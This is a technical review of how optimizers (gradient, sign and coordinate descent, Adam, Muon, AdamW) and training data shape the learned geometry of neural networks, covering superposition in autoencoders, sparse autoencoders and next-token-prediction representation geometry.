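The results so far are about gradient descent, which takes the step that reduces the loss fastest for its length. Which step does this depends on how we measure length. If we measure a step by its largest entry, the best step moves every weight by the same amount, which is called sign descent. If we add up the absolute values of the entries, the best step changes only the weight with the largest gradient, which is called coordinate descent.

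Suppose a linear classifier starts at zero and has one training example, (2, 1), with label 1. The gradient is then always proportional to (2, 1). Scaled to a margin of 1, the three methods give different solutions:

| Method | Norm it minimizes | Weights | Output on (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Ordinary norm | (0.4, 0.2) | 0 |
| Sign descent | Largest absolute weight | (0.33, 0.33) | −0.33 |
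| Coordinate descent | Sum of absolute weights | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |

The first two directions are 18 degrees apart. The input (1, −2) is orthogonal to the training example, so we might hope that training would not change its output. Gradient descent leaves the output unchanged, but the other two methods cause spillover, which is a change in outputs that the training was not meant to affect. One raises the output and the other lowers it.

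*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich et al., 2024) extended Lyu and Li's theorem to all methods of this kind. In a homogeneous network, each method leads to KKT points of the margin problem, with that method's norm replacing the Euclidean norm.

Their experiments also suggest that the final margin only partly explains generalization. When they trained networks on labels generated by a smaller, sparse network, coordinate descent generalized best, as expected from its preference for sparse weights. But switching from gradient descent to coordinate descent after the network had reached perfect training accuracy improved test accuracy only marginally, much less than using coordinate descent from the start. The early phase of training, which the theorem doesn't cover, seems to have mattered more than the late one.

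### Adam and Muon

Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to 1 or −1, so Adam behaves like sign descent. Muon, a newer optimizer, works on whole matrices and makes all the singular values of an update equal.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that Adam approaches a KKT point for the largest absolute weight, and that Muon approaches one for the largest singular value of any weight matrix. Developers often use Muon for the matrices and Adam for the remaining weights. The relevant norm is then the larger of the two quantities, after multiplying the singular value by the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's. The ratio of the learning rates can therefore affect the direction of the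 solution.

These proofs assume that the direction of the weights converges and that the network is smooth, which an ordinary ReLU network is not. They also require the learning rate to decay faster than t^(1/L − 1), which is about t^(−0.67) for three layers.

For Adam, the assumption about the learning rate is crucial. In *Watch Your Step* (2026), Gronich and Vardi studied constant and slowly decaying learning rates. For deep linear networks with more than two layers and a constant rate, they proved that Adam doesn't maximize the margin for any fixed norm. The loss eventually falls so fast that the running average of squared gradients mostly reflects the large gradients from earlier in training. The relative step sizes of the weights therefore become fixed at values that depend on the early phase.

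Adam still maximizes a margin in this case, but the margin is measured in a weighted norm whose weights depend on the training run. In one construction with two training examples, changing only the initial weights moves the limiting direction continuously over a region. Predicting the direction would first require predicting the early gradients.

The speed of training is easier to predict. In the same regime, the loss is eventually multiplied by about √β₂ at each step, where β₂ sets how slowly Adam's running average of squared gradients decays. At the common value of 0.999, the loss falls tenfold about every 4,600 steps, whatever the learning rate. Three-layer ReLU networks trained on MNIST closely matched the predicted rate.

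All these results leave out a small constant that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are tiny, this constant dominates and Adam starts to behave like gradient descent. In an MNIST experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues, that happened only at losses below 10⁻⁷, so ordinary runs probably never reach such low losses.

### Weight decay

Developers usually train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. This weight decay can stop the weights from growing without limit. With learning rate η and weight decay δ, Adam moves a weight w by at most about η per step, while the decay shrinks it by ηδ|w|. The decay balances Adam's largest step at |w| = 1/δ.

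Xie and Li (2024) proved a formal version of this idea in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*. If AdamW converges, it reaches a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the loss while keeping every weight between −1/δ and 1/δ. In the example with input (2, 1), both weights would end up at 1/δ. This is the same direction that sign descent gives, but the norm now also settles at a final value.

The theorem doesn't require a homogeneous network or perfect accuracy, so it can apply to transformers, the networks behind today's language models. It assumes that every step uses the whole dataset and that Adam's memory for gradients is no longer than its memory for squared gradients. Xie and Li tested it on a small two-layer transformer. The largest weight stayed within the bound or approached it for three choices of the two memory settings, but not for the default ones. They attribute this exception to combining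 the defaults with a large ηδ. In typical fine-tuning, ηδ is much smaller.

The more serious problem for fine-tuning is that the bound is too loose. A weight decay of 0.1 allows weights of up to 10, far larger than most weights in a language model. Getting close to the bound takes on the order of 1/(ηδ) steps, or about a million with this weight decay and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

Similar results hold for other optimizers. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), if Muon with weight decay converges, it keeps the largest singular value of each matrix below 1/δ. For gradient descent, *ImpMIA* (2025) points out that weight decay preserves the form of the KKT equation, so each neuron's weight vector is still a weighted sum of training examples. But every example that activates the neuron now contributes, and with the logistic loss, each example's coefficient is proportional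 to the probability the network gives to the wrong label.

### Does any of this apply to transformers?

Transformers are not homogeneous, because all the usual designs have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and many also have biases. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, showed that the weights of networks with these components still converge in direction if two conditions hold. The deviation from homogeneity must grow more slowly than the highest power of the weights in the output, and the training loss must fall below a threshold, which is lower for networks that deviate more. With a further smoothness condition, the limit is a KKT point, as before.

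The result covers biases, skip connections and common activation functions such as GELU and SwiGLU. However, its margin problem uses a simplified network that keeps only the terms with the highest power of the weights. In the network u·(x + W₂ReLU(W₁x)), for example, the first x comes from a skip connection. Multiplying all the weights by 10 multiplies the skip connection's contribution by 10 and the other path's by 1,000. As the weights grow without bound, the skip connection stops affecting the margin problem, although real transformers depend heavily on skip connections.

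The theorem doesn't cover two standard parts of a transformer, normalization layers and softmax attention. Normalization layers rescale activations to a standard size, so doubling the weights just before one changes almost nothing. Softmax attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others, turns scores into proportions that add up to 1. The outputs of both operations stay bounded however large their inputs become, and the definition used by Cai and colleagues excludes such operations. They think the definition could be generalized.

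Fine-tuning does meet the assumption about the loss, since it normally uses cross-entropy. For more than two classes, Lyu and Li define the score as the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any wrong class. In language model fine-tuning, the classes are tokens.

Perfect accuracy is a much harder condition to meet, because the model would have to rank the correct next token first at every position in the training answers. This is impossible if the same text appears with two different continuations. Even without such conflicts, the original theorem guarantees nothing until the total loss falls below log 2. For a dataset with a million answer tokens, that is an average loss of 0.0000007 per token, and fine-tuning usually stops long before the loss gets that low.

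## What geometry do autoencoders learn, and when do features overlap?

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a smaller hidden layer and then reconstructs the input from it. To do this well, the network has to keep as many of the input's features as possible in the hidden layer. This makes autoencoders useful for studying norms and angles directly, especially since researchers can create the data themselves and so know the true features.

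### The linear autoencoder

A linear autoencoder has two matrices. The encoder W₁ turns an input x into a hidden activation h = W₁x with k dimensions, and the decoder W₂ turns h into the reconstruction W₂W₁x. The loss is the squared distance between inputs and reconstructions. A classical theorem shows that the loss is lowest when W₂W₁ projects each input onto the principal subspace, the k-dimensional space that captures the most variance in the data. The principal directions are the axes of that space, ordered by the variance along each.

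The loss determines only which subspace the hidden layer represents. As with word embeddings, replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ for any invertible matrix G leaves every output unchanged. Suppose the data have three coordinates, whose squares sum to 4, 1 and almost 0 across the dataset, and the hidden layer has two dimensions. An encoder that copies the first two coordinates keeps the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) at right angles. If the encoder also multiplies the second coordinate by 1/4 and the decoder reverses the scaling, the angle between them falls to 28 degrees and the loss stays the same.

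An L2 penalty limits this freedom. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. It proves that the decoder is the transpose of the encoder at every minimum, and that only rotations and reflections of the hidden space remain free. These change what each hidden neuron responds to but preserve all norms and angles. The penalty also shrinks each principal direction in the hidden layer by a factor of √(1 − λ/σ²), where σ² is the sum of the squared data along that direction. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives a hidden angle of 74 degrees, and the angle approaches 90 degrees as λ goes to zero.

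A 2018 paper stated a theorem that one can read the principal directions off the decoder of an ordinary linear autoencoder. Kunin and colleagues discovered that the paper's code used an L2 penalty, without which the theorem is false. The theorem was withdrawn after they got in touch.

Gradient descent can have the same effect without a penalty if the two layers start out balanced. As in other linear networks, gradient flow conserves the difference W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂. If this difference is zero at the start and training reaches the minimum, G can only be a rotation or reflection. For example, an autoencoder with one weight in each layer reconstructs its input exactly whenever w₁w₂ = 1. Training ends at w₁ = w₂ = 1 if the weights start out equal and positive. If w₁ starts out positive and w₁² − w₂² = 3.75, training ends at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5. Both solutions have zero loss, but the hidden activations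 are twice as large in the second.

Penalizing each hidden dimension by a different amount fixes the individual axes as well. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) proved that each hidden dimension then matches one principal direction, up to its sign, at every minimum. Gradient descent finds the right subspace quickly but takes very long to rotate the hidden dimensions into line with those directions. Convergence is slower when the ratio between the steepest and shallowest curvature of the loss at the solution is larger. By the paper's formula, this ratio is at least 580 for ten hidden dimensions with variances 10, 9, …, 1, and at least 6,170 for twenty with variances 20, 19, …, 1. The rotation barely affects the training loss, so a flat loss curve does not show that the hidden layer has stopped changing.

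### Adding a ReLU

A linear autoencoder cannot usefully store more features than it has dimensions. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues can, because it puts a ReLU after the decoder:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each input xᵢ is one feature, which is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The i-th column of W, Wᵢ, is that feature's direction in the hidden layer. The loss is the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ is the weight on feature i's squared error.

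The decoder is the transpose of the encoder by design, so rotating the hidden space leaves the outputs unchanged, but stretching it changes them. The loss can therefore determine norms and angles, which it can't do in a network whose encoder and decoder are separate.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. Storing a feature at length 1 removes its cost from the first sum, and any overlap adds to the second. The best solution stores the most important features at right angles and drops the rest.

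With the ReLU, the loss on an input where only one feature is active, at strength 1, becomes

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)².

A negative dot product now adds nothing to the loss, because the ReLU turns it into zero. A slightly negative bias b also zeroes out small positive ones. As features become sparser, fewer inputs have several active features, so the whole loss gets closer to this formula.

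In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, the ReLU reads out a single active feature exactly, but it fails when two are active. If both have strength 1, each reduces the other's reading by 0.5, so the network reconstructs (1, 1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the strengths are 1 and 0.4, the readings before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.1, and the ReLU sets the weaker feature to 0.

Whether the triangle is worthwhile depends on how often this happens. Suppose each feature has importance 1 and equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The table compares the average loss of three arrangements in two dimensions. Stored features have length 1 and no bias, and the network replaces each ignored feature with its average.

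| Arrangement of three features | p = 0.1 | p = 1/3 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles, one ignored | 0.090 | 0.222 | 0.250 |
| Triangle | 0.017 | 0.222 | 0.563 |
| Two opposite each other, one at right angles | 0.020 | 0.222 | 0.500 |

As p rises past 1/3, the best solution switches from the triangle to ignoring one feature. A tiny change in the data can therefore move the best angle between two features from 120 to 90 degrees and the best norm of the third from 1 to 0.

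If two such features share one dimension, the network can store them in opposite directions or ignore the less important one. Storing both is better for p below 1/3 when the features are equally important, but this threshold falls to about 0.08 when the second is only a tenth as important. Elhage and colleagues trained networks across a grid of sparsities and importances and found similarly abrupt boundaries between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension.

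The loss from superposition also depends on how later layers read the features. Shi and colleagues note that when two sparse features share one dimension, a ReLU can recover almost all the variance of both, while any linear readout misses at least half.

### Regular shapes

When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 30 hidden dimensions on 400 equally important and sparse features, the features formed small regular groups: opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and square antiprisms (a cube with its top face twisted). Different groups lay in orthogonal subspaces and did not interfere with each other.

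To detect these shapes, they computed each feature's dimensionality, the share of a dimension that it gets to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes the feature itself. In the triangle, this is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3, or two dimensions shared among three features. Opposite pairs give 1/2 and pentagons 2/5. The measured values clustered at such fractions. Elhage and colleagues thought the pattern was probably at least partly peculiar to their toy model.

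*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) explains why the groups are separate. In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, the features' dimensionalities added up to almost exactly the number of dimensions. The paper proves that if the sum is exact, the features must split into groups in orthogonal subspaces, and each group must form a "tight frame". In a tight frame, the squared dot products of the group's vectors with a unit vector add up to the same number for every unit vector in their subspace. For the triangle, that number is 3/2.

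The theorem narrows down the possible geometries a lot, but its assumption is an observation about trained networks that Ivanov and colleagues have checked only in toy models. The theorem also doesn't determine which features end up in which group. Ivanov and colleagues only hypothesize that these arrangements are stable under gradient descent.

### Do correlated features sit close together?

Features in real text are correlated, which changes the angles between them. Elhage and colleagues studied features that always switch on together but have independent strengths. If there were enough dimensions, such features ended up at right angles, which makes sense because any overlap would cause errors every time they appeared. Even with two sets of ten correlated features in only ten dimensions, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal, and the overlap was between the sets.

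With fewer dimensions, correlated features took neighbouring directions. Three correlated pairs in two dimensions formed a hexagon, with partners at neighbouring corners. The partners merged as features became more frequent. No pair merged when features were active up to about 5% of the time, and all three had merged at 25%. A merged pair shares one direction, (a + b)/√2, and the network can store only the pair's average, so strengths of 1 and 0.6 both come back as 0.8. Features that never appear together pointed in opposite directions, where their interference is harmless.

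In the toy model, correlated features can be orthogonal, close together or identical in direction, depending on how many dimensions are available. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that correlated features are close together much more often when the correlations are realistic, because interference can then help reconstruction. Suppose two features always have the same value. If they share a direction and each has a squared norm of ½, then each supplies half of its own reading and half of the other's, and both readings are correct. Their total squared norm is 1, compared with 2 if they were stored at right angles.

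If the data lie in an m-dimensional subspace, a linear autoencoder can reconstruct all d features with a total squared norm of m. Storing the features separately and filtering out interference with a ReLU needs a total squared norm of about d. Weight decay therefore favours the linear solution, in which features overlap, especially when m is much smaller than d.

Prieto and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia text. They trained a ReLU autoencoder to reconstruct which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding stop words, appeared in a passage. With 200 hidden dimensions, related words such as names or sports terms formed clusters. With 800, the clusters were weaker, but weight decay restored them. Any implicit bias of gradient descent towards small weights in this network was therefore too weak to replace weight decay.

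The months of the year formed a circle, as they do in real language models, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The network barely reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only input word, but reconstructed it much better when related words were present. The other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it.

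The two studies differ mainly in their data. In Elhage and colleagues' data, the correlated pairs were independent of each other and the partners within each pair had independent strengths, so no small subspace contained most of the variance. In ordinary text, a few broad topics account for much of the co-occurrence between words.

The arrangement of features depends on the number of hidden dimensions as well as the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a ReLU autoencoder on 12 features with circular correlations. With fewer than 6 hidden dimensions, the features formed a circle. With 6 to 10, they formed opposite pairs, and with 12, they were at right angles. In the Wikipedia model, the features for months became nearly orthogonal at a width where those for Roman numerals still overlapped. We can know the word correlations, width and weight decay before training, but there is no general formula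 yet for predicting which arrangement the model will learn.

Such shapes can also arise without correlation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another, and its city vectors formed a map of the country. Each pair of cities appeared only once in the data, so no cities were correlated. The network had learned coordinates because the task required them. A linear probe (a simple readout fitted to the vectors) predicted the positions of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Predicting the geometry of a language model may therefore require knowing what the model computes with its features as well as how often they appear together.

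### What the loss leaves to the training run

Most of these results describe which geometry has the lowest loss, and that may not be enough to predict the angle between two particular features. Suppose six identical, independent features form three opposite pairs in three dimensions. There are 15 ways to pair them, all with the same loss, so the loss can't determine whether features 1 and 2 are opposite or orthogonal. That depends on the random starting weights and the order of the training data.

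*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) measured how much the angles between feature vectors vary across random seeds. In each setting, the researchers trained ten networks from different seeds and, for every pair of networks, correlated the cosines between the same classes' feature vectors. With 30 classes in 10 dimensions, the average correlation was 0.17 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.26 when the inputs were correlated in pairs, and 0.88 when the correlations ran across all the classes. The angles in one network therefore explain only about 3% of the variation in another's when inputs are uncorrelated, compared with about 77% when correlations run across all the classes. Predicting the angles from the data alone could work only in the latter case.

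Gradient descent can also miss the arrangement with the lowest loss. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features in two dimensions and made one feature rarer than the others. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer, the best arrangement switched from a pentagon to two opposite pairs, with the fifth feature dropped. Training often got stuck in an arrangement with higher loss, so they trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. For small networks that also had a ReLU in the hidden layer, they trained 1,000 and showed the best. Their figures are therefore better evidence of which arrangements minimize loss than of what one training run will find, and fine-tuning a large model is usually a single run.

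The geometry also changes during training. In some runs of one experiment, two sets of three correlated features first formed an arrangement like that of a linear autoencoder and later spread out into an octahedron. In larger networks, the loss dropped suddenly when features jumped from one dimensionality to another. Stopping training at a different time can therefore give a different geometry, as in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues.

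### Can training recover the true features?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the reverse task of recovering the original feature directions from activations in which features already overlap. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true directions minimize the SAE's loss in the limit of extreme sparsity, if the dictionary is large enough and no two features have a positive dot product. But this result doesn't guarantee that training reaches that minimum.

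In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) proved what they describe as the first guarantee for the training process itself. Their algorithm trains the weights by gradient descent but adjusts the biases separately, so that each neuron is active on a chosen fraction p of the inputs. A neuron can learn a feature that appears in a fraction f of inputs if p is at least roughly f and at most roughly the smaller of √f and d·f, where d is the dimension of the activations. For example, in a layer with 1,000 dimensions, a neuron meant to learn a feature present in one input in 10,000 should be active on between 0.01% and 1% of inputs. Under these conditions, with high probability, at least one neuron converges to each feature within a constant number of steps.

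The proof assumes that the feature directions are random. In the simplest version of the theorem, every input contains the same small number s of equally strong features, but the analysis also covers more general mixtures. The number of neurons per feature has to grow roughly like p⁻ˢ, which is about a million for p = 1% and s = 3, ignoring constants. Far fewer were enough in simulations. With 128 features and s = 3, a dictionary of 512 neurons (four per feature) recovered features well over a wide range of p.

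Standard SAEs don't have this guarantee. A common type, TopK, keeps only the K most active neurons for each input. Chen and colleagues tested it on artificial data where half of the inputs contained 3 features and the other half contained 20. With K = 20, the SAE found 98% of the 128 true directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. With K = 50, it found only 23% that accurately, although it found 95% with a similarity of at least 0.8. Most of the learned directions were therefore off by 26 to 37 degrees, which is a large error when measuring the angle between two features.

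Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with 66,000 neurons on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using six random seeds. Between any two runs, on average, only about 0.3% of the TopK neurons had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Their own method raised this to 0.4%.

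## Can a language model's geometry be computed from its training text?

Unlike an autoencoder, a language model learns to predict the next word. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) showed that this training also favours a particular geometry, which one can compute from the training text before training starts. The paper's predictions concern the model's last layer and matched small transformers well. There is less evidence for large models, and most of it concerns special groups of words, such as the months.

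### Which words can follow which contexts

At its last layer, a language model has a vector h for the context (the text so far) and a vector w for each word in its vocabulary. Real models use tokens, but words make the examples easier to read. The dot product w·h is the word's logit, and the word's probability is proportional to e^(logit).

The transformer that computes h is too complicated to analyse, so Zhao and colleagues leave it out and treat the vector of each context as a free variable, which training can set to any value. This unconstrained-features model assumes that a large enough network can produce whatever vectors it needs. The logits are then the product of a matrix of word vectors and a matrix of context vectors, so the model is a two-layer linear network.

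Most words never follow a given context in the training text. Their probability should be zero, but e^(logit) is always positive, so training keeps pushing their logits down relative to the others, and the vectors grow without limit, as in classification. Words that do follow the context need only finite differences between their logits. If "tea" follows a context nine times as often as "milk", its logit should be higher by log 9, or about 2.2. In the long run, the part of the logits that separates possible from impossible words outgrows the part that encodes frequencies, so it determines the directions of the vectors.

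The growing part depends on what Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, call the data-sparsity matrix. It has a row for each of the V words and a column for each distinct context. If k different words follow a context somewhere in the training text, each of them gets the entry 1 − k/V in that column, and every other word gets −k/V. Each column therefore adds up to zero. Here is the matrix for four words and three contexts:

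| | She drank the | He poured the | They parked the |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| milk | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| car | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| van | −½ | −½ | ½ |

This matrix has a single mode, with strength √3. Its word part is (½, ½, −½, −½) and its context part is (1, 1, −1)/√3. Multiplying each part by the square root of the strength, as in a balanced two-layer network, gives the word vectors and the context vectors. The vectors for "She drank the" and "He poured the" therefore point in the same direction, and the vector for "They parked the" points in the opposite direction. "Tea" and "milk" also share a direction, opposite to "car" and "van". The context vectors are about 1.15 times as long as the word vectors. A larger matrix has many modes, and each word or context has one coordinate per mode.

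Strictly, the theorem concerns a slightly different matrix, one with the smallest nuclear norm among those that meet two conditions. In each context, all possible words must have equal logits, and those logits must exceed the logit of every impossible word by at least 1. The data-sparsity matrix always meets these conditions. It is the exact solution in the example above, and it closely approximated the solution in the less symmetric cases that Zhao and colleagues examined.

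It also gives a simple estimate of the angle between any two contexts. If a words can follow one context, b words can follow the other and o words can follow both, the cosine is roughly

(o − ab/V) / √(a(1 − a/V) · b(1 − b/V)).

The angle is about 60 degrees for two contexts that each have 10 possible next words, 5 of them shared, in a vocabulary of 1,000. It depends only on which words can follow the contexts, not on their topic, so the same formula would apply to harmful prompts that all lead to the same refusal opening.

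### How close does training get to the limit?

The vectors for two contexts with the same possible next words should end up pointing in the same direction even if the words' frequencies differ, but this can take an extremely long time. Suppose "tea" is nine times as likely as "milk" after "She drank the" and nine times less likely after "He poured the". Once the logits of possible words are on average 10 above those of impossible words, the impossible words have a total probability of less than 0.01%. But the smallest vectors that produce these logits for the two contexts are 47 degrees apart. A gap of 100 would reduce the angle to 16 degrees, but the impossible words would then have a total probability below 10⁻⁴³.

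The third context, "They parked the", separates from the other two much sooner. At a gap of 10, it is already 156 degrees from each of them. The coarse pattern can therefore be right long before training gets near the limit.

The theorem also applies to gradient descent only indirectly. Zhao and colleagues add a penalty on the squared size of the vectors, let the penalty shrink to zero and use this limit as a stand-in for long training. In *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, Thrampoulidis (2024) proved a result for gradient descent itself when the context vectors stay fixed and only the word vectors are trained. If the data allow the loss to approach its lower bound, the solution splits in the same way. One part converges to values that reproduce the word frequencies, and the other grows in a maximum-margin direction.

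When both sets of vectors are trained, the problem is no longer convex, and Zhao and colleagues call the equivalence a heuristic. Matrix-completion experiments by Arora and colleagues give reason for caution, because their two-layer linear networks did not find the solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

### The link to neural collapse

A simpler version of this geometry first appeared in image classifiers. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020 that if training continues long enough, the last-layer vectors of all images in the same class become nearly identical. The vectors of different classes become equally long and spread as far apart as possible, so that the cosine between any two of V classes is −1/(V − 1). This is called neural collapse. The cosine is −0.5 for three classes, which gives the triangle from the toy model of superposition, and −0.11 for ten.

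Researchers developed the unconstrained-features model to explain neural collapse. A classifier is the special case of next-word prediction in which only one "word" can follow each context. If every class also has the same number of examples, all the modes of the data-sparsity matrix are equally strong, and all pairs of classes are equally far apart. In text, many contexts allow several words, and some words share more contexts than others, so the angles can reflect similarities in meaning or grammar.

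Even with one label per example, unequal class sizes change the geometry. Zhao and Thrampoulidis give the modes for data where half of the classes have R times as many examples as the other half. For four classes and R = 10, their formulas put the vectors of the two common classes 117 degrees apart and those of the two rare classes 85 degrees apart. With balanced data, every angle would be 109 degrees. The vectors of the common classes are also 1.4 times as long as those of the rare classes. In this case, both lengths and angles follow from the number of examples in each class, which a developer knows before training.

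### Tests on small transformers

Zhao and colleagues tested their predictions on three datasets, two of them based on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories:

| Dataset | Words or tokens | Distinct contexts | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handmade sentences | 30 | 16 | 4 layers, 128 dimensions |
| Simplified TinyStories | 104 | about 400 | 4 layers, 128 dimensions |
| 100 TinyStories | 128 | about 100,000 | 12 layers, 256 dimensions |

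They trained each model until its loss was within about 0.001 of the lowest possible value. They then scored how closely the cosines between the model's vectors matched the predicted ones, with 1 being a perfect match. On the first two datasets, the score rose towards 1 during training, and the final pattern emerged early. The contexts "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" ended up close together, as did verbs such as "go", "eat" and "sing".

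The simplified stories were an easier test, because Zhao and colleagues had swapped in synonyms to create groups of contexts with identical next words. The full prediction required too much computation for the 100 unmodified stories, so they approximated it with the data-sparsity matrix. Contexts with the same possible next tokens aligned closely, and contexts with none in common had low similarity. The word vectors showed no visible pattern.

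The architecture also affected the result. A 20-layer network without attention, with about eight times as many parameters as the transformer, reproduced only the coarse pattern. In another experiment, a transformer learned to predict characters from contexts of different lengths. Contexts that ended in the same characters got similar vectors, even when different characters could follow them. The unconstrained-features model can't explain this, because it doesn't include the contents of the contexts.

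### Why concepts become directions

The data-sparsity matrix gives angles between individual words or contexts, whereas safety-relevant features are abstract concepts such as harmfulness. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why such a concept would have a single direction. In its model, each word corresponds to a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "female". A context determines some of these concepts and leaves the others open. The concept "female" has a single direction if the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" is parallel to the vector for "woman" minus the vector for "man".

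The loss alone can produce part of this structure. If the model learns the same odds of female to male regardless of the other concepts, the differences between female and male must be parallel within the space spanned by the contexts that leave gender open. Outside that space, the loss requires some probabilities to be zero, and the result depends on gradient descent.

Suppose f₁ is the vector of a context that requires a female word and f₀ is the vector of one that requires a male word. Both stay fixed during training. Let Δ be the difference between the vectors of a female word and its male counterpart. In the simplified problem that Jiang and colleagues analyse, training lowers

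e^(−Δ·f₁) + e^(Δ·f₀).

This is the loss of a linear classifier that has to give f₁ a positive score and f₀ a negative one. Δ therefore approaches the maximum-margin direction, by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues. Every pair of words has the same loss, so all the differences approach that direction, wherever they start. If f₁ = (3, 1) and f₀ = (−1, 3), the direction is f₁ − f₀ = (4, −2).

A second theorem covers the case where the context vectors are also trained. If the vectors involved start orthogonal and equally long, the word differences also align with the context difference f₁ − f₀. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space roughly meet this condition.

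In simulations with three to seven concepts, Jiang and colleagues trained on all the conditional probabilities instead of the simplified problem. The average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97, and training with Adam gave a similar pattern. In the language model Llama-2-7B, the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same text aligned better with word differences for related concepts than with those for unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

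This theory is less useful for predicting the angle between two different concepts. In simulations with enough dimensions, concepts became nearly orthogonal even when they were statistically dependent, and different concepts were nearly orthogonal in Llama-2 too. A cosine of 0.3 between insecure code and toxicity, for example, would need another explanation.

### Evidence from large models

Building the data-sparsity matrix for a large model's training text takes a great deal of compute, so Zhao and Thrampoulidis took the modes for GPT-2 from the model's word vectors. Combining the signs of several modes picked out meaningful groups of words, but this explains the geometry after training rather than predicting it.

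Two studies from 2026 made the problem manageable by choosing words with a symmetry. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words appear near each other. If Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j together, and PᵢPⱼ is what chance would give, they define

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

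Mᵢⱼ is 0 if words i and j appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they appear together three times that often. In simple word-embedding models with enough dimensions, the dot product of the vectors for words i and j is approximately Mᵢⱼ.

For two months, M depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues proved that the months' vectors must then form a closed loop whose coordinates are sines and cosines of the time of year. Their formula has one free parameter, which describes how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance. The predicted shape matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models.

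The loop persisted even after every sentence that mentioned two months was removed, because many other words also vary with the season. Deleting the text that connects two concepts may therefore leave the angle between them largely unchanged.

*Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (Du, He and Su, 2026) applied a version of the unconstrained-features model to small groups of words, such as the days of the week in answers to prompts like "Starting on Monday, when will you finish the project?" If changing the day in the prompt simply shifts the distribution of answers, the dot product of two days' vectors depends only on how many days apart they are. For interchangeable words, such as colours in answers about people's favourite colour, the angle between every pair of vectors is the same, as in neural collapse. Open models such as Mistral-7B approximately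 showed both patterns.

The proof by Du and colleagues requires only as many dimensions as the group has words, which large models easily have, but it leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. It also assumes a fixed limit on the size of the vectors, and in practice that limit would depend on weight decay. The match may therefore reflect weight decay rather than implicit bias.

Both studies support the idea that text statistics shape a large model's geometry. But they test cases where symmetry already determines much of that geometry, and refusal and toxicity have no comparable symmetry.

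Corpus averages seem to explain more than these special cases. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that these averages capture much of how a token's average representation changes from layer to layer, and how a model develops early in training. But whether a request is harmful usually depends on how its words combine, which an average for each token can't capture.

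### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem of Zhao and colleagues requires at least as many dimensions as words, but Llama-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions for 32,000 tokens. The condition may be stricter than necessary, since a transformer with 64 dimensions and 104 words learned a similar geometry in one of their experiments. Zhao and Thrampoulidis hypothesize that a model with too few dimensions keeps the strongest modes, which it also learns first. An experiment on artificial data with squared error supported this.

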